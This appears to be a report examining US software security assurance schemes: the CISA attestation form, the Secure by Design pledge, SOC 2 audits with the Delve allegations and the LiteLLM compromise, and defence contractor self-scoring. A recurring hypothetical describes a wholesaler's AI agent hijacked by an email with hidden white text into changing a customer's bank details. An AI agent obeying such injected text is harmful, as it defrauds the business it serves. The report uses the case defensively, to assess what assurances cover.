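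Under the order, vendors would send CISA machine-readable attestations and "high-level artifacts", which are records showing that they followed the practices. CISA would check every form for completeness and continuously validate a sample against the records. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results by vendor and product version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

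None of this could begin until officials amended the federal procurement rules. OMB had 30 days to propose contract language, and the council in charge of the rules then had 120 days to review it. If both had used all their time, the review would have ended on 15 June 2025. On 6 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which deleted the whole process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* noted at the time that three rule changes from the original 2021 order were also still pending.

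The June order left M-22-18 in place, so agencies still had to collect signatures that CISA would no longer check. On 23 January 2026, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, withdrew the requirement in memo M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Vought (2026) called the scheme "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware.

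Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may continue to use CISA's form and may write contracts that entitle them to an SBOM on request. Vought told agencies that choose this option for cloud services to specify an SBOM of the running system.

### Whether the scheme deserved to end

"Unproven" is a fair description, because no published evidence shows that vendors that signed the form had fewer breaches or fixed flaws faster than they otherwise would have. But Vought cited no evaluation showing that the scheme had failed, and the agency-by-agency policies that replace it are just as unproven.

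Defenders can reply that the government ended the scheme before it reached the stage that would have made signatures informative. CISA had planned to build up gradually, and in May 2024 its supply chain leader, Shon Lyublanovits, described a "crawl, walk, run" approach, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA seeks feedback on final common form for secure software self-attestation* (2024). A signature is weak evidence of a control if most vendors without the control sign anyway, as the invented example of 100 vendors illustrated. Random checks with published results could have discouraged false attestations, and would have produced the first data on how many there were.

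This reply is persuasive about what the government failed to learn, but less so about how much the checks would have achieved. CISA would have compared one set of vendor documents with another. Records can show that a company has a policy on multi-factor login and that its staff ran a vulnerability scanner. They are less likely to reveal an intruder in the build system, like the one at SolarWinds. Nearly five years after the original order, it was also reasonable to doubt that effective checking was close.

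The complaint about burden is harder to assess because it depends largely on what replaces the form. With the form, a vendor could give every agency the same document. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the change as a move from uniform requirements to a decentralised approach whose practical effect is still unclear. If each agency writes its own questionnaire, vendors will do more paperwork than before. The neglect of hardware is a reason to add hardware requirements, not to drop those for software.

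Agencies have given few public signs of what they will do instead. In February 2026, the Department of Transportation's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* page still asked vendors to email the form and told them not to file it in CISA's repository. In July, *Software Attestation*, from NASA SEWP, a purchasing programme that serves many agencies, still described M-22-18 as binding and recommended that buyers search the repository. Both pages may be out of date rather than evidence of a decision to keep the form. The General Services Administration has since written a contract clause for AI, which is covered in a later section.

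### What the form covers in an AI agent

If a federal agency had bought the wholesaler's agent in 2025, the vendor would have had to sign the form, because the agent is a cloud service that the vendor updates continuously. A truthful signature would have offered some reassurance that the vendor protected its build systems. This matters because someone who tampered with the agent's code could reach every customer's data at once.

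Yet the form mentions none of the agent's six safeguards. Some of the vocabulary overlaps, which could mislead a buyer who skims the form. It covers separation between the vendor's development systems, but not between different customers' data. It requires logging of access to those systems, while the wholesaler needs a record of the emails its agent read and the changes it made. The form doesn't limit what the agent may do, require it to wait for human approval or restrict how long a model supplier keeps data.

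Prompt injection arguably falls under clause 4, since it is a security vulnerability. But a vendor could satisfy that clause by using tools that look for ordinary coding errors, without ever testing its agent with a hostile email. The form may also not cover the language model, because if another company supplies it as a component, the agency need not collect an attestation from that company. The agent's vendor could switch models without signing again, as long as its development practices stayed the same.

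NIST has extended the underlying framework to generative AI. Its SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adds practices for companies that train models and for those that build them into products. These practices include protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from tampering, checking data for signs of poisoning before training, and validating model inputs and outputs, which is relevant to prompt injection. The document covers the development of AI systems but not their deployment or operation, so it gives little guidance on permissions or human approval.

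The form CISA had released four months earlier had no clause on models or training data. Executive Order 14144 would have required OMB and CISA to incorporate a general update of the SSDF into the form. *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), the June order, kept the update but dropped the requirement to add it to the form. An agency that wants a vendor to attest to an AI agent's safeguards now has to write its own questions.

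## CISA's Secure by Design pledge

On 8 May 2024, two months after CISA released the attestation form, 68 software companies signed the agency's Secure by Design pledge, a public promise to improve the security of their products in seven ways. The pledge is not legally binding, and companies that sell nothing to the government can also sign it. Outsiders can check more of the pledge than of the form, because the pledge mostly concerns finished products, while the form concerns how vendors build them.

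### What signers promise

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers business software, including cloud services. Signers promise a "good-faith effort" to work towards its goals over the following year. A company that makes measurable progress on a goal should publish an account of it within that year, while a company that makes none is encouraged to tell CISA what it tried and what obstacles it met. Each company decides how to demonstrate progress and may start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. A company that already meets a goal need only describe how.

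The page says that CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". CISA also chose not to remove signers that do nothing. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, argued in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that keeping them on the list lets customers see who has not followed through.

CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Some companies complained that the agency was trying to regulate software security by other means.

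Multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes users prove their identity with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. CVE records are entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The table starts with the goals that outsiders can check most easily.

| Goal | What signers work towards | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Publishing a policy that lets the public test products, promises no legal action against good-faith testers, provides a way to report flaws and allows publication | Whether the policy exists and says all this |
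| CVE records | Publishing timely records of serious flaws, each with the type of flaw and the product affected | Whether published records are complete, but not whether any are missing |
| Default passwords | Reducing passwords that are the same in every copy of a product | Any product the outsider can install, but not the vendor's whole range |
| Evidence of intrusions | Giving customers better records for investigating attacks | Which logs a product includes, and whether they cost extra |
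| MFA | Increasing its use among customers | Whether it is on by default; usage figures come from the vendor |
| Security patches | Increasing the share of customers who install them | Whether updates are automatic; installation figures come mostly from the vendor |
| Classes of vulnerability | Reducing one or more types of flaw across products | Very little |

Cable made a similar distinction. CISA could track CVE records and disclosure policies itself, but it had no single source of data on default passwords or classes of vulnerability and relied on what companies published.

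A class of vulnerability is a group of flaws with the same cause. In SQL injection, for example, a program pastes what a user types into a database command, which lets an attacker type a command of their own. Developers can prevent the whole class by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command. An outsider usually cannot see whether they have done this throughout a product, and counts of published flaws can be misleading. Suppose a product has 100 such flaws, and researchers find and publish ten in a year. The vendor then removes half the flaws, searches harder and publishes 20 of the remaining 50. The count has doubled, although the product is safer. CISA warns signers to expect such a rise in the short term. The count would fall if a vendor stopped looking for flaws.

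### What signers have reported

The most concrete reports concern multifactor authentication (MFA). *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, an article in The Record, followed five signers for the first six months. In it, Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in MFA for the first time since April 2024. AWS also began requiring MFA for administrator accounts in July 2024. Okta, which sells login systems, reported that 91% of its customers' administrators used MFA and set a target of 100%. Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, a change any customer could test.

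None of these reports shows what the pledge achieved. AWS started counting before it signed, did not say what share of its customers the 700,000 represented, and described itself as already "well aligned" with the pledge the day it joined. Okta's 91% is the share of administrators using MFA at one moment, so it does not show how many started after the company signed. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, had met several of the goals before it signed. It turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said this had measurably increased patching, but The Record's article gives no figure.

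Microsoft went beyond the pledge in June 2024, when it began publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to patch. But it had been labelling other flaws by type since January, four months before the pledge. Its April 2025 progress report cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security for 11 months, a measure of effort that doesn't show what the work achieved.

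Because companies can define progress themselves, it is also hard to tell when one has finished. Sophos, a security company, said after six months that it had achieved the "core requirements" of all seven goals. In July 2025 it said it had made progress on all seven but had not fully realised every one. Both statements may be true, since Sophos had set itself further targets, but a buyer could not have told from the first how much work remained.

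Nobody seems to know how many signers published no reports. Cable counted about 15 concrete reports in late October 2024, when there were 248 signers, but no company had yet reached its deadline. The first 68 signers reached theirs in mid-2025. Around that time, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page linked to reports from only ten companies, so at least 58 of the original signers were missing. Some of them had published reports elsewhere. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security testing company Bugcrowd, had credited Google, Tenable and Trend Micro with sharing their progress, and none of the three was on CISA's page. Cable had expected the page to expose companies that reported nothing, but it cannot do so because it is incomplete.

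### Claims of success and the programme's decline

CISA was calling the pledge a success within six months, when Cable said that it had "exceeded expectations" and was having significant effects across the internet. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, cited the growth to more than 250 signers as a significant shift towards making secure design standard practice. But signing required little of companies, so the number of signers is better evidence of the pledge's popularity than of security.

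Ellis, whose own company had signed, praised the pledge but thought that a lack of transparency and accountability among some signers had limited its effect. Another critic, writing on the power industry site Energy Central, argued that commercial vendors will always put revenue and speed to market ahead of security. The critic also pointed out that most of the code in modern products is open source, and that it is unclear who could sign a pledge for a changing group of volunteers. A signer can still take responsibility for the open-source code it ships, as the attestation form required, but the pledge has no goal for this.

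Old types of flaw are still common. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes an August 2026 review in which CISA found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities involve types of flaw that have been on an annual list of the worst 25 nearly every year since 2019. This does not show that the pledge failed, because the catalogue also covers products from companies that never signed and products released before 2024.

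Cable had said that CISA planned to have a civil society organisation assess signers' progress independently, because it did not want to be both "the convener and the arbiter". No such assessment appears to have followed. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and the programme's two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025. That July, Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025) reported that CISA probably lacked the resources to expand Secure by Design. Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts.

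CISA still invites companies to join the pledge by email, although the team that created it no longer exists. The list had grown to 367 signers by June 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Bright Defense. Someone at the agency evidently still adds names, but it is unclear whether anyone works on the pledge full time. The pledge still has its original seven goals, although officials had considered adding more in the second year.

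### What a fair comparison would need

No published study appears to compare companies that signed the pledge with similar companies that did not. CVE records are the best place to start such a comparison because they are public and the pledge specifies what they should contain. A researcher could measure the share of each company's records that name both the type of flaw and the affected product.

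The main difficulty is that signers chose themselves. Companies that already had good security could sign at little cost, and several of the signers that reported progress were in that position. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of complete records rose from 70% to 85% among signers and from 50% to 62% among similar companies that did not sign. Signers would end up 23 points ahead, but they started 20 points ahead. A fairer estimate compares the changes:

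effect = (signers after − signers before) − (others after − others before) = 15 − 12 = 3 points.

This calculation assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Several years of earlier data would show whether they had been improving at the same rate. Even then, a company may have signed because it was about to improve anyway. It would help to compare companies that signed in 2024 with companies that signed in 2026, using data from before the second group signed, since both groups chose to sign.

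A study should also count only records that companies wrote themselves, because other organisations write or complete many records. Exploited flaws would be a more important outcome but harder to compare. Attackers concentrate on widely used products, many of which are sold by signers such as Microsoft, Cisco and Fortinet, so signers could have more exploited flaws than non-signers even if their code were better.

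The available evidence on CVE records covers the whole industry and is discouraging. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, said that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lack a machine-readable identifier (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck added that many possible measures of quality "can be measured today, but simply aren't shared publicly". Lord and Zabierek may eventually supply some of the missing data through a nonprofit they founded in November 2026 to measure the state of software security, among other aims (Zabierek and Lord, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*).

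### What the pledge leaves out for agents

Some large sellers of AI agents have signed the pledge. An older copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267 names, including Microsoft, Salesforce and IBM. SAP, ServiceNow, HubSpot, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, but any of them may have signed since.

Even if the vendor of the wholesaler's agent had signed the pledge and met every goal, the email with hidden white text might still work. MFA keeps strangers out of employees' accounts, but the agent is already logged in when it reads the email. The pledge has no goal for limiting an agent's permissions, requiring human approval or keeping each customer's data separate. Its logging goal is more useful because CISA suggests that vendors include records of who accessed or created business data. These could help the wholesaler discover that its agent had changed a customer's bank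 details, though they might not show which email caused the change.

A vendor could choose prompt injection as the class of vulnerability it works to reduce, though the pledge doesn't mention it. The approach that works for SQL injection does not work well for prompt injection, because a language model has no separate channel for commands.

The goal on CVE records covers serious flaws only if customers have to install a patch or there is evidence that attackers have used the flaw. This limit matters for agents because most run on the vendor's servers, so customers have no patch to install. If a researcher reported a way to hijack the wholesaler's agent and the vendor fixed it before any known attack, the vendor could keep the pledge without telling anyone. The disclosure policy would help somewhat, because it allows researchers to test products and publish what they find. A buyer should ask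 whether the vendor's policy treats prompt injection as a vulnerability.

### Pledges and codes for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, invites companies to sign its AI Trustworthy Pledge. The pledge's four principles are safe and compliant systems, transparency, ethical accountability and privacy. These are much vaguer than CISA's goals, and a buyer would struggle to show that a signer had broken one. The association offers assessments separately, through a certification programme covered in a later section.

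The UK government instead publishes detailed voluntary codes that companies follow without signing. Its Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, sets out 14 principles for software vendors, which can assess themselves against it. In January 2026 the government recruited companies including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as "ambassadors" to promote the code, but their role does not include checking whether vendors have adopted it.

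The UK's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is more relevant to agents. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, and several match the wholesaler's safeguards. Under the code, developers should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, make human oversight possible and test the system's security before release, ideally with independent testers. Operators should log what the system does. The code also lists indirect prompt injection, the method used in the white-text email, among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

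The UK does not check whether companies follow the AI code, and there is no list of companies that have promised to, so a vendor's claim to follow it is no better supported than any other claim on its website. The European standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a technical standard that outside assessors can test against. In the meantime, the wholesaler could ask its vendor for a signed statement of which principles the agent meets and how.

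## SOC 2 reports and the Delve affair

Companies that sign CISA's pledge report on their own progress, whereas a vendor seeking a SOC 2 report hires an independent accounting firm to examine its controls and give an opinion on them. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that enterprise buyers increasingly rely on these audits when choosing vendors. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that prepares companies for SOC 2 audits, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies this.

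### What the auditor examines

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria for SOC 2. They fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security. The vendor decides whether to add the other categories and which of its products the audit covers.

A criterion sets a goal, such as limiting access to data, and the vendor chooses controls to meet it. The AICPA supplements the criteria with "points of focus", which help auditors judge whether a vendor has met the goal. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* gives an example from the 2022 revision, which is that nobody should approve or test their own changes to a system. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a vendor does not need a control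 for every point of focus, as long as its controls materially meet the criteria. Two vendors with clean reports may therefore have quite different safeguards.

In a SOC 2 report, the vendor describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor designs a test for each control, records the result and writes the opinion.

Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* defines two types of report. A Type I report covers whether the vendor designed its controls properly, and a Type II report covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often three to twelve months. A Type I report is mainly evidence that a control exists. Neither type requires the auditor to attack the product.

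For a Type II report, the auditor usually checks a sample of cases. Suppose a vendor makes thousands of changes to its code each year, and a second engineer is supposed to review every one. The auditor picks 25 changes at random and asks for proof of the review. If engineers skipped the review for a share *d* of all changes, then

chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one skipped review = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

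An auditor who samples 25 changes has a 72% chance of noticing if engineers skipped 5% of reviews, but only a 22% chance if they skipped 1%. Sampling detects frequent control failures well but often misses rare ones, and an attacker may need only one failure.

An auditor who finds a failure lists it in the report as an exception, and qualifies the opinion if the problem is serious enough. A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence) that the listed controls met the criteria during the period. It does not mean the product is secure, and it does not cover changes made after the period ends.

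Many vendors also hold a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An outside body audits whether the company has a working process for identifying and managing its security risks. The certificate is a short document that is usually valid for three years, with yearly checks. A SOC 2 report is long and usually confidential, and gives a buyer far more detail about individual controls and how the auditor tested them.

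### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor's work

The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that Anderson criticised in the Common Criteria.

Compliance platforms can make this conflict worse. These software companies help vendors collect evidence for an audit and often introduce them to an auditor. An auditor whose strictness displeases one vendor loses one fee, but an auditor that gets most of its clients through a single platform could lose nearly all of them by rejecting that platform's evidence.

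Professional rules are supposed to counteract these incentives. Accountants must be independent of the companies they audit, and the AICPA requires firms in its peer review programme to have their work reviewed every three years (*Peer Review Summary*, 2025). Outsiders can consult at least some of these review records. The compliance platform Secureframe collected 24,041 of them for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits.

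Peer reviewers work from samples too. A reviewer who reads one SOC 2 file can judge whether the tests look reasonable but cannot tell whether the firm gave 50 other clients the same tests and results.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve promised to use AI to get companies through compliance in days instead of months. It was founded in 2023, went through the startup programme Y Combinator, and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation, according to Strike Graph, a competitor.

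In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was publicly accessible, and that the reports were fraudulent. The main account of what followed is *Delve*, by the company's accuser, deepdelver (2026), who claims to work for one of these clients. It reproduces a reply in which Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. Kaushik called the email's claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid.

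The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and deepdelver searched them for shared passages. A sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of them (99.8%), and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. Strike Graph misreads the 99.8% figure when it describes the reports as having 99.8% identical text.

Shared descriptions can be legitimate, because companies that use the same platform and cloud services may have many of the same controls. Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. That explanation is less convincing for the parts that an auditor is supposed to write. deepdelver found that some drafts contained the tests, their results and the final opinion before the client had described its system or signed anything.

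The analysis also found that all 259 Type II reports gave the same reasons for leaving certain controls untested. According to the reports, no client had had a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to key staff during the period. That is very unlikely to be true. If each client had even a 5% chance of such a staff change, and these chances were independent, the probability that none of the 259 made one would be

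0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017,

or about one in 590,000. If the count is right, somebody almost certainly pasted this text into the reports without checking it. The drafts alone do not show whether it was still there when the auditors signed. An honest auditor could have tested the controls later and replaced it. According to deepdelver, auditors simply signed the template, and two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months.

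Other allegations rest more on personal experience. The author describes ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place, and passing results for employees who had not done their security training. The author also admits that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when buyers relied on them. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable, but the company's conduct gives the author a reason to blame Delve.

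On 20 March, Delve responded that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, and that only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports and opinions. According to TechInformed, Delve also said that customers can bring their own auditor. Delve's response does not settle who wrote the drafts, because an auditor can sign a conclusion that somebody else wrote. Corporate Compliance Insights cautioned that the allegations remained unproven.

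Delve had also told clients that none of its customers had ever failed an audit, according to deepdelver. This could be innocent, since a good platform would help companies fix problems before the auditor arrived. But if vendors pass whether or not their controls work, a report is useless to a buyer. In the formula for signed attestations, *s* and *f* would both be 100%, so the chance that a vendor's control works would still be *w* after the buyer saw the report.

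### How customers, investors and accountants reacted

Several clients announced that they were moving to Delve's rivals, and Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Two of its investors also reacted, but neither reaction shows whether the audits were sound. Insight Partners removed a blog post explaining why it had invested. Y Combinator cut ties in early April, though Strike Graph reports that it acted mainly because of a separate allegation, that Delve had sold another startup's open-source software as its own.

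Customers may have more to lose than Delve's investors. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable.

Before the allegations became public, some buyers seem to have noticed problems that the audit had not revealed. According to deepdelver, many large companies never opened the report and only recorded that the vendor had one, but others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. Deepdelver says their own company had no penetration test to show and lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work.

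The AICPA has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. In a May 2026 alert, it told peer reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes audits implausibly fast or shows other warning signs, reviewers may compare about five of its audits, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that audits not tailored to the client's risks are "nonconforming", meaning they do not meet professional standards. A firm with such audits may have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its finished work.

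This addresses the weakness that the Delve allegations exposed, because a reviewer who compares several reports will easily see copied conclusions. But three years can pass between reviews, and a high-volume firm could sign hundreds of reports in that time. The AICPA's concern predates the allegations. The journal ran an article titled "Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility" in February 2026, a month earlier.

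### The LiteLLM compromise

Four days after Delve's public denial, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Delve customer. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application use more than 100 language models through one interface, and developers download it millions of times a day. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification, and Delve had handled the certification work (Apostol, *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*).

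The attack began with Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its software for known flaws:

1. On 19 March, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's build system had no fixed version of Trivy specified, so it fetched and ran the malicious one.
3. The malicious code stole the key that LiteLLM used to publish releases.
4. On 24 March, the attackers used the key to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software.
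5. Computers that installed these versions sent passwords and cloud access keys to the attackers.

The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM, whose own cloud service and official Docker image were unaffected. The malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed a researcher's computer. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Strike Graph reports that an extortion group claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data. One of the resulting lawsuits names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants.

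A proper audit would not necessarily have prevented the attack. An auditor would probably have counted the use of Trivy in LiteLLM's favour, because scanning for flaws is a recognised security control. The malicious version of Trivy also appeared only five days before the attack, while a Type II report covers a period that has already ended. A careful auditor might have objected to other weaknesses that TechInformed describes, including a long-lived publishing key stored where the build system could read it, but it is impossible to know whether LiteLLM would then have fixed them in time. The attack also does not confirm the allegations against Delve, since companies with properly audited controls suffer breaches too.

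The case shows how little a buyer can learn from a SOC 2 badge on a website. A developer could not tell from LiteLLM's badge who had performed the audit, whether the audit covered the free package as well as the paid service, or whether any control protected the release process. A lock file that specified an older version of LiteLLM would have protected the developer better. After the attack, LiteLLM hired Delve's competitor Vanta and began looking for new independent auditors.

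### What SOC 2 covers in the wholesaler's agent

The wholesaler's vendor could earn a clean SOC 2 report without testing its agent against a single hostile email, because the AICPA's criteria do not require a specific defence against prompt injection. Some of the agent's safeguards do fit the existing criteria well, and two guides offer suggestions for vendors. Roval AI's *SOC 2 for AI agents*, itself a vendor's guide, matches restricted permissions to the access criteria and monitoring for prompt injection to the criteria on detecting attacks. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* lists logging a model's behaviour and recording every change to the model.

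| Safeguard | Where it fits | What a clean report may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Security | Whether the wholesaler's own administrator has set them sensibly |
| Human approval | Processing integrity, if the vendor chose that category | Whether the agent can make the same change without approval by another route |
| Prompt injection defences | Security, if the vendor lists them as a control | How many attacks get through |
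| Isolation | Security | Whether a hijacked agent can misuse the access it is supposed to have |
| Logging | Security | Whether the log includes every email the agent read |
| Data retention limits | Confidentiality or privacy, if the vendor chose either | Whether the model supplier really deletes the emails |

The last row reflects the carve-out method, a common practice in which a vendor excludes its suppliers' controls from the audit. The auditor then checks how the vendor oversees its model supplier, perhaps by reading the contract, but does not examine the supplier's servers. A buyer should therefore look for exclusions in the system description.

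Even if the vendor lists an injection filter as a control, the auditor may confirm only that the filter was on and that staff responded to its alerts. State of AI quotes the accounting firm Linford & Co as advising that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system, but not on its output. An auditor could still examine the results of attack tests if the vendor included those tests among its controls.

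The SOC 2 criteria may soon mention prompt injection. In August 2026, the version in force still dated from 2017, with points of focus from 2022 (Tevora, 2026). In October 2026, the AICPA proposed new points of focus on AI, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the monitoring of models. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the new criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA is also consulting on how vendors should describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It is piloting a separate certification for AI agents, which a later section covers.

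If prompt manipulation becomes only a point of focus, a vendor may still not need a control for it, but the proposal would give auditors a reason to ask about it. Vendors could adopt the new criteria early, so the wholesaler could ask its vendor to do so and to include prompt injection test results in its next report.

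## Defence contractors and liability for false security claims

US defence contractors have reported scores for their own security since 2020, and auditors, consultants and government assessors have since examined some of these companies. Comparing the reported scores with the examiners' findings is an unusually direct way to judge how far buyers can trust self-attestation. Contractors that knowingly report a false score risk heavy penalties, unlike signers of CISA's pledge, so their record helps to show whether penalties keep vendors honest.

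### A score between 110 and −203

Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, have had to follow NIST SP 800-171. The standard's 110 security requirements, which include multi-factor login and encryption, apply to the contractor's own computer systems, not the products it sells. At first, contractors could mostly vouch for themselves by writing a plan that described their controls, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*.

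In September 2020, the Pentagon published a rule that made contractors report a score as well. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. The deductions total 313, so a contractor that meets none of the requirements scores −203. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to report the total but not the result for each requirement. A score of 95 could therefore mean 15 minor gaps or three serious ones.

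The 2020 rule, Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), distinguishes three depths of assessment. Contractors carry out the Basic assessment themselves, while Pentagon staff carry out the Medium and High ones. The scoring manual, the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), assigns every Basic score a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated it. Yet for most contractors it was the only score available. The Pentagon had checked contractors' compliance only "in some instances", as it later acknowledged in Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

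### What the checks found

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. In 2022, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. If the ten were a random sample, this would suggest that at least 74% of such contractors were in violation, because a lower share would produce ten out of ten less than 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). But the inspector general may not have chosen them at random, and a contractor that meets 109 of the 110 requirements is still in violation.

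Some of the gaps were not trivial. A presentation by the Pentagon's assessors (DCMA, 2022) lists multi-factor login and approved encryption among the ten requirements that contractors most often failed.

In August 2026, MeriTalk reported on a study in which 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all (97%) had hired a service provider or adviser to help them prepare. The other 37% presumably thought they were ready too, and contractors that had not yet faced an assessor were probably less well prepared. The same month, Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reported that self-reported scores were rising but that contractors doubted their accuracy.

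The best-documented false score belongs to MORSECORP, a contractor to the Army and Air Force in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* sets out what the company admitted:

1. In January 2021, it reported a score of 104.
2. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the score was −142.
3. In March 2023, the government served it with a subpoena about its security.
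4. In June 2023, 11 months after hearing from the consultant, it corrected the score.

MORSECORP had reported gaps worth six points, while the consultant found gaps worth 252 of the possible 313, a difference that judgement alone could hardly explain. The company also admitted that it had used an outside email provider without making sure it met the government's security standard. In March 2025, MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. According to *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025), this was the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

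The case and the inspector general's findings together suggest that a self-reported score is weak evidence, even when the requirements are specific and the signer faces penalties. The case alone does not show how common wrong scores are, because the government pursued this contractor for having one.

### CMMC and the suspended move to outside assessment

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet requirements that already apply to them. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the programme's three levels.

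| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Planned assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | By the contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | By an accredited outside firm if the information is defence-related, otherwise by the contractor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110 plus 24 more | By Pentagon assessors, every three years |

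Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The Pentagon planned to introduce the programme in four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. Phase II would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026. Phase III would have added Level 3 in 2027, and Phase IV would have extended the programme to all covered contracts in 2028.

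On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II before it began, along with all later phases. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" as the reason. Officials must now remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts. The 110 requirements still apply, and the Pentagon will enforce them through self-assessments and a limited number of government checks.

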